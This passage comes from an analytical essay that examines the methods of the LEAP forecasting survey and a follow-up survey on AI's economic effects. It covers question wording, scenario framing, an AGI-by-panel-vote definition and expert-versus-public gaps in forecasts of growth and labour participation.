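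A reader can also work backwards from the published figure to the respondent's probability of rapid progress. If *a* is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, *b* is the share who would choose it otherwise, and *s* is the respondent's answer, then that probability is (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). This assumes that the respondent understood the question and answered in the way the scoring rewards.

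| Panelists choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panelists choosing it otherwise | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

An answer of 23% could therefore come from someone who thinks rapid progress very unlikely or from someone who gives it a one-in-three chance.

### The correction and the defence

The institute had corrected the report by 2 December 2025, about three weeks after releasing it. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its forum post announcing the panel.

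The corrected report matches the question asked, but nobody knows which question participants thought they were answering. According to titotal, the superforecaster David Mathers said he had misread it, so even skilled forecasters could make the mistake. The questionnaire's wording also made the mistake easier. Before the scenario descriptions, participants read an instruction to select the one that "best represents your views", which sounds like a request for their own opinion.

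The institute still defends asking forecasters how a panel will vote. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario has come true, and without an agreed outcome the institute can't measure anyone's accuracy. Karger also argued that the format separates one person's quirks from the group's judgement. In his example, a stubborn panelist named Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, but he can still make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say.

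In reply, titotal says that one number can't separate Bob's views from his opinion of his colleagues. Someone might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognize it, or because she thinks the panel will vote at random. This objection seems right, and it matters more for a study of beliefs than for a forecasting contest. As a remedy, titotal proposes asking people directly for the chance of each scenario, then asking separately how the panel will vote. The institute could score the second answer and use the first to learn what people believe.

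Karger also objected that the mistake has little effect on the report's main findings. He is right about the gap between experts and the public. The scenario question supplies only one of the 68 forecasts behind the finding that experts expect faster progress, and the public's figure was higher on that one, so leaving it out would slightly strengthen the pattern. But most of the other questions concern a particular test or industry, so readers who want a single figure for how fast AI will advance are likely to pick the one from the scenario question, which the institute's announcement also used.

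### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the "slow" one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help. In that scenario, AI also resolves most customer complaints and produces songs as good as a major label's. No option describes a world in which AI hardly improves after 2025. Bouchard worries that this makes substantial progress look like the minimum and raises everyone's expectations.

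In a later comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. As evidence that the scenario is ambitious, Bouchard cited a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. The Metaculus question includes some conditions that the scenario doesn't, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

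One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that people only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still assign their percentage to it. The author added that a longer list of scenarios would make the survey more tiring, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The reply addresses the missing option but not the possible effect on people's expectations. A participant can fully understand "best match" and still take the middle scenario as the normal one. Measuring this effect would require comparing two versions of the question. A random half of participants could see a fourth scenario with almost no progress, which would add little work.

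Progress since the survey has also made the slow scenario look less ambitious, at least for programming. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model was already completing software tasks of about three hours with 80% success. Its success rate would be lower on eight-hour tasks, but the scenario requires AI to complete only about half of those by the end of 2030. The household robots support Bouchard's objection better than the programming does.

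Under the "best match" rule, a panelist should choose "rapid" if AI in 2030 falls between the moderate and rapid scenarios but slightly closer to rapid, even if AI can't write a prize-winning novel or cure a cancer. So a 23% chance that "rapid" is the best match doesn't mean a 23% chance that everything in its description will happen.

### Does the public really expect more?

The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages don't overlap (about 22% to 24% for experts and 25.5% to 26.4% for the public), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Confusion about the question is a much better explanation.

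The text runs to more than 1,000 words over three and a half pages, and the question appears only at the top. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on a whole survey, or about five minutes per question if they divided their time evenly, and they spent part of that writing an explanation. Many people would need nearly all of the five minutes just to read the scenarios. Experts took about 50% longer. The public probably misread the question more often, though no one has tested this.

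More misreading could also lower the public's average. Suppose everyone shares the views of titotal's expert. People who understand the question would answer 36%, and those who give their own belief instead would answer 23%. If half the public and a fifth of experts misread it, the public's average would be about 29% and the experts' about 33%. The public would then appear to expect less progress than the experts, even though their beliefs are the same. If people instead expect the panel to be reluctant to say "rapid", as in the last row of the earlier table, more misreading would make the public appear to expect more progress.

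Some lay respondents may also have been unsure and given each scenario 33%. If seven in ten members of the public answered like the average expert and the other three did this, the public's average would be 26%, which is what the survey found.

Even among people who understood the question perfectly, the experts were predicting a vote by people like themselves, while the public was predicting a vote by specialists and may have had its own ideas about them. Someone who thinks AI experts exaggerate might give rapid progress only a 10% chance, but expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That person's answer would also be 26%.

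On a direct question about AI's impact in the same survey, experts gave higher forecasts than the public, as they usually do. Experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a technology of the century, such as electricity, and the public gave 43%. The two questions cover different things, capability in 2030 and impact by 2040, so both results could be accurate. But a three-point gap on such a confusing question is weak evidence that the public considers rapid progress more likely than experts do.

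### AGI by majority vote

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast another vote. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this, assuming it happens.

Unlike the polls that leave AGI undefined, the institute set out two requirements for a commercially available system:

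- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the institute's announcement defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit, and a system could fail at an entire occupation and still meet it if it could do most tasks overall. A system that beats nearly all lawyers but not the very best might meet only the two-part definition, and one that costs 50 times as much as a person could meet only the footnote's. The two-part definition appears beside the results, so they are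 probably based on it.

More than half of the panel will either agree or not, so an answer of 80% can only be a probability, whereas in the scenario question it could also be read as a share of votes. But the date is still when the panel agrees, which could be years after AGI arrives. Checking 90% of the tasks in every office occupation would be an enormous job, and panelists already disagree about whether AI has reached the slow scenario. The panel could also agree too early, after an impressive demonstration.

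The case for using a vote is weaker here too. The institute uses votes to score people, but by the experts' own figures the panel has only about a 20% chance of agreeing by 2039. As with LEAP's other distant questions, a far-off prize is a weak incentive, and by the 2050s the panel may have entirely different members or no longer exist.

The announcement gives AGI forecasts for experts and superforecasters but none for the public. The nearest comparison from the same survey is the question about eight-hour software tasks, where the public's median date was seven years later than the experts'. That suggests the public would also give a later date for AGI, but not how much later.

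### From "if it happens" to an overall date

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates are conditional, because they assume that the agreement happens this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives an overall one:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
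|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the panel's agreement is about 40% likely by 2050. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so linear interpolation gives an overall median of 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance and a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% overall chance by that year.

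The announcement's heading for these results gives the experts' median forecast as AGI by 2050. The heading omits the vote and the condition, but the text below it explains both correctly.

The conversion is only approximate because the 80% and the conditional dates are separate medians, which may come from different people. Three invented experts show how much this can matter:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
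|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| Emil | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Farah | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 20%. If Dora's conditional answer were 50%, Emil's 70% and Farah's 20%, the two medians being multiplied would stay the same, but the median overall chance would rise to 48%. The institute has everyone's individual answers, so it could calculate each person's overall chance and publish the median.

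Comparing a conditional date with an unconditional one can make a group look more optimistic than it is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the unconditional 50% date for HLMI was 2047. That is only three years before LEAP's 2050, which is conditional on the milestone arriving this century, but about ten years before LEAP's more comparable date of 2057 or 2058. The milestones also differ, since HLMI includes physical tasks and doesn't depend on a vote.

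Conditional dates can also mislead when both groups use them. Suppose the public gave a 50% chance that the panel will agree before 2100, with a conditional median of 2045. That date is five years earlier than the experts' 2050, but the public's overall chance of agreement by 2045 would be only 25%, compared with about 31% for experts by straight-line interpolation. The public would look more optimistic because its date excludes the 50% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100.

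## A survey on AI's economic effects: does the gap reappear in a second sample?

LEAP's finding that experts usually expect faster progress than the public rests on one panel of experts and one panel of lay people. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put some of the same questions to new samples between October 2025 and February 2026. LEAP's panelists then answered a shortened version of this survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Readers can therefore compare the public with experts twice on AI progress, economic growth, labour force participation and wealth concentration.

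### Who took part

The full survey took eight hours on average, far longer than a LEAP survey.

| Group | Invited | Final sample | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4,866 | 121 (69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers) | $100 an hour |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | $60 an hour |
| Public | 1,395 | 401 | $30, later $40, for the whole survey |

A member of the public who spent the average eight hours on the survey earned at most $5 an hour. The team offered prizes for good explanations, whereas LEAP also pays for accuracy. The team recruited the public through CloudResearch Connect, the platform LEAP uses. About two-thirds of these participants were aged 25 to 44, and the team reweighted only the economists' results.

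For each economic outcome, people gave an overall forecast and one for each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The overall forecast should fall between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios can't coherently expect 5% overall. The team asked experts and superforecasters to review answers like this but didn't contact the public. It then excluded the answers that were still incoherent.

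This rule removed 26% of the public's forecasts for growth by 2030 and 7% of the experts'. The published figures for the public therefore leave out many people who were confused or careless, while LEAP's figures include nearly all of its 706 lay respondents. The exclusions changed the public's median forecasts for growth and participation only slightly.

### What a repeat can show

An observed gap between two groups has four parts:

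observed gap = real gap + faults shared with other surveys + this survey's own faults + chance

A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. Suppose chance typically moves a gap by 1 percentage point, while the quirks of a single survey, such as a wrong starting figure, typically move it by 5. An 8-point gap is then eight standard errors from zero, with a minuscule *p*-value. But the typical error from both sources together is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1 points, so the gap is only about 1.6 times the typical error.

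If a second survey with new respondents and a new questionnaire finds a gap of similar size, the gap is unlikely to come from chance or the quirks of one questionnaire. A successful replication is therefore stronger evidence than a tiny *p*-value from a single survey.

Repeating a survey can't reveal faults that both versions share, and these two share several. The Forecasting Research Institute worked on both, and LEAP's first two authors, Connacher Murphy and Josh Rosenberg, also co-wrote the new paper. Both surveys describe the same three scenarios. Both lay samples come from the same online platform and consist of people willing to complete long forecasting exercises, some of whom may have taken part in both surveys. If such people are less worried than other Americans about losing their jobs to AI, both surveys will contain the same error.

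Both surveys also show people current figures before asking for a forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest that their respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data they were shown, which would pull every group's forecasts towards the same number and could hide a real gap. A survey by a different team, with a probability sample and its own questionnaire, would be a much more independent test.

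### The gap in work hours did not return

The new survey also asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. LEAP's experts had forecast 18% and its public respondents 10%. The new survey showed respondents only the range for late 2024, 1.3% to 5.4%, and left out LEAP's faulty starting figure of 2%.

This time the medians were 10% for economists, 12% for AI industry and policy experts, 10% for superforecasters and 12% for the public. The public's median matched that of the AI experts and was slightly above that of the economists. Most of the change was in the experts' forecasts.

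The reason isn't clear. The new question referred to the beginning of 2030, and people also gave forecasts for the three scenarios, which may have changed how they thought about the question. A different mix of experts could also have contributed, although LEAP found few differences between professions. The coherence rule removed 43% of the public's answers to this question, so the public's figure comes from unusually careful respondents.

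The new survey is also too small to rule out LEAP's result. Its 95% confidence intervals run from 10% to about 18% for both groups of experts, and from 8% to 15% for the public. The public's median isn't very stable either, since it rises from 12% to 15% if one counts only people with usable forecasts for both 2030 and 2050. Still, the gap looked secure in LEAP and is missing from the new survey, so its direction is now in doubt as well as its size. The new survey didn't repeat LEAP's questions about FrontierMath or self-driving cars, so it doesn't test those gaps.

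### The chance of rapid progress

All groups gave similar answers on whether AI would advance substantially. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, adds together each group's average probabilities for moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The totals are 61% for economists, 62% for AI experts, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters.

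The groups differed more on the rapid scenario alone. These are the medians, with the middle half of answers in brackets:

| Group | New survey, October 2025 to February 2026 | LEAP, February to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (7% to 20%) | 20% (10% to 30%) |
| AI industry and policy experts | 15% (5% to 20%) | 23% (12% to 30%) |
| All experts | 10% (5% to 20%) | 20% (10% to 30%) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (5% to 15%) | 15% (10% to 28%) |
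| Public | 19% (5% to 25%) | 20% (15% to 29%) |

The public's median was nine points above the experts' in the new survey, but the two medians were equal in LEAP. The public's median was nearly the same in both surveys, while the experts' was twice as high in LEAP as in the new survey.

Karger and colleagues say that the experts' higher figures in the LEAP survey could be due to its different sample or later dates. The dates are a weak explanation, because LEAP experts' forecasts barely changed over time. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a 10% to 30% chance both in June 2025, before the new survey began, and in February 2026. The mix of professions can't explain much either, since the figure for economists alone rose from 10% to 20% between the two surveys.

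A difference in wording is a more promising explanation. The new survey asked how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice of an expert panel, while LEAP originally asked what share of panelists would choose it. Someone who is sure that the panel will split 30%, 50% and 20% between slow, moderate and rapid should answer 20% for "rapid" to LEAP's original question but close to 0% to the new one. Karger and colleagues don't print the wording LEAP used in February 2026. If LEAP kept its original question, its answers should be less extreme than the new survey's, which is what the results show. A quarter of the public gave the slow scenario at least 60% in the new survey, compared with at least 35% in LEAP. The corresponding figures for experts were 60% and 31%.

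The nine-point gap between the medians also exaggerates how much the public and the experts differed in the new survey. The public's average for rapid progress was 18%, about three points above the experts', the same small lead as in LEAP's first survey. But before answering, everyone in the new survey read that LEAP's experts had given "rapid" an average of 22.3%. The public's median of 19% was the closest of any group's to that figure. Some of the public's lead could come from lay people staying near a number attributed to experts.

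### What AI can do and what it would change

Economic forecasts combine a belief about how capable AI will become with a belief about what AI of that capability would do to the economy. If *p* is the probability of a scenario and *g* is expected growth in it, overall expected growth is

*p*(slow) × *g*(slow) + *p*(moderate) × *g*(moderate) + *p*(rapid) × *g*(rapid).

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical forecasters. The first gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise, for an overall forecast of 4.4%. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise, for an overall forecast of about 2.8%. If the first forecaster also gave rapid progress a 10% chance, the first forecast would fall to 2.6%, slightly below the second, so the two disagree almost entirely about AI capability.

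Two groups can also reach the same overall forecast by combining different beliefs. The public and experts nearly agreed about overall growth. In the new survey, the experts' median forecast for average annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% and the public's was 2.4%, compared with 2.7% and 2.5% in LEAP. Superforecasters gave 2.5% in both surveys. In the new survey, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 2% to 3% for both experts and the public.

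There is a larger difference when everyone assumes the same AI scenario. The labour force participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, leaving out those in the armed forces or institutions such as prisons. It was 62.6% in early 2025. The table gives median forecasts for 2050, first assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress:

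| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation, new survey | 59.5%, then 55% | 59.1%, then 54.6% | 60%, then 58% |
| Participation, LEAP | 60%, then 52% | 60%, then 55.8% | 60%, then 60% |
| Annual growth, new survey | 2.4%, then 4% | 2.2%, then 4% | 2.2%, then 4.5% |
| Annual growth, LEAP | 2.5%, then 5% | 2.4%, then 3.4% | 2.8%, then 5% |

In both surveys, the public expected rapid AI progress to take fewer people out of the labour force than experts did, but the gap was smaller in the new survey. The public's median forecast for the participation rate under rapid progress was three percentage points above the experts' in that survey and eight points above in LEAP. At the current size of the US population, those gaps equal about 8 million and 22 million people.

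Part of the increase comes from the choice of experts. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the new survey and 23% in LEAP, which also included computer scientists, whose median was 50%. The economists' median was 55% in both surveys, so the public's gap with economists alone grew less, from three points to five. Experts' and the public's answers also overlap a great deal. In the new survey, the middle half of experts forecast between 47% and 60% under rapid progress, and the middle half of the public forecast between 50% and 63%.

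Neither group consistently expected AI to affect growth more than the other group did. Under rapid progress, the public's median growth forecast was half a percentage point above the experts' in the new survey and equal to it in LEAP. The results for wealth were also inconsistent. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for the share of US wealth held by the richest tenth of households in 2050 was 80% for both groups in the new survey, but 81% for experts and 78% for the public in LEAP.

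In the new survey, the public gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than experts did but expected it to affect participation less. A pollster who asked only about jobs could easily mistake the public's forecast of higher participation for scepticism about AI progress.

### Where the scenarios stop working

The conditional forecasts don't completely separate beliefs about AI's capability from beliefs about its effects. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but not its progress over the following 20 years. One economist in the new survey expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whichever scenario held in 2030, so this person took "slow" to mean later progress rather than weak AI in 2050. If lay people and experts imagine different progress after 2030, their forecasts for 2050 will still partly reflect beliefs about capability.

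The forecasts for 2030 have the opposite problem, because they are for participation at the beginning of the year, almost 12 months before the date that defines the scenarios. Some of the AI in the rapid scenario might not yet exist when the government measures the participation it is supposed to affect.

Karger and colleagues also examined disagreement within each group by dividing the variance in its forecasts into several sources. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. The public's figures were similar, at 17.5% and 0.8%.

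Economists didn't expect the scenarios to change growth very much. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. An economist at the lower quartile gave the rapid scenario about a 7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20%. Shifting those 13 percentage points of probability from the moderate scenario to the rapid one raises expected growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. By contrast, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts under rapid progress ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. Some of that spread may still reflect disagreement about AI, because the rapid scenario combines office work, science and robotics, and two people can imagine different AI capabilities under it.

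The public and economists disagreed much more about policy than about the economy. Among the public, 57% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, even though the two groups' overall forecasts for growth and participation were close. Public demand for stronger measures is therefore poor evidence that the public expects faster AI progress than economists do.

Once the 2030 results are known, researchers can check which group's overall economic forecasts were more accurate. But they can score at most one of the three conditional forecasts for each outcome, because only one scenario can come true. If AI progress is moderate, they won't learn whether the public or the experts were right about how rapid progress would have affected jobs.
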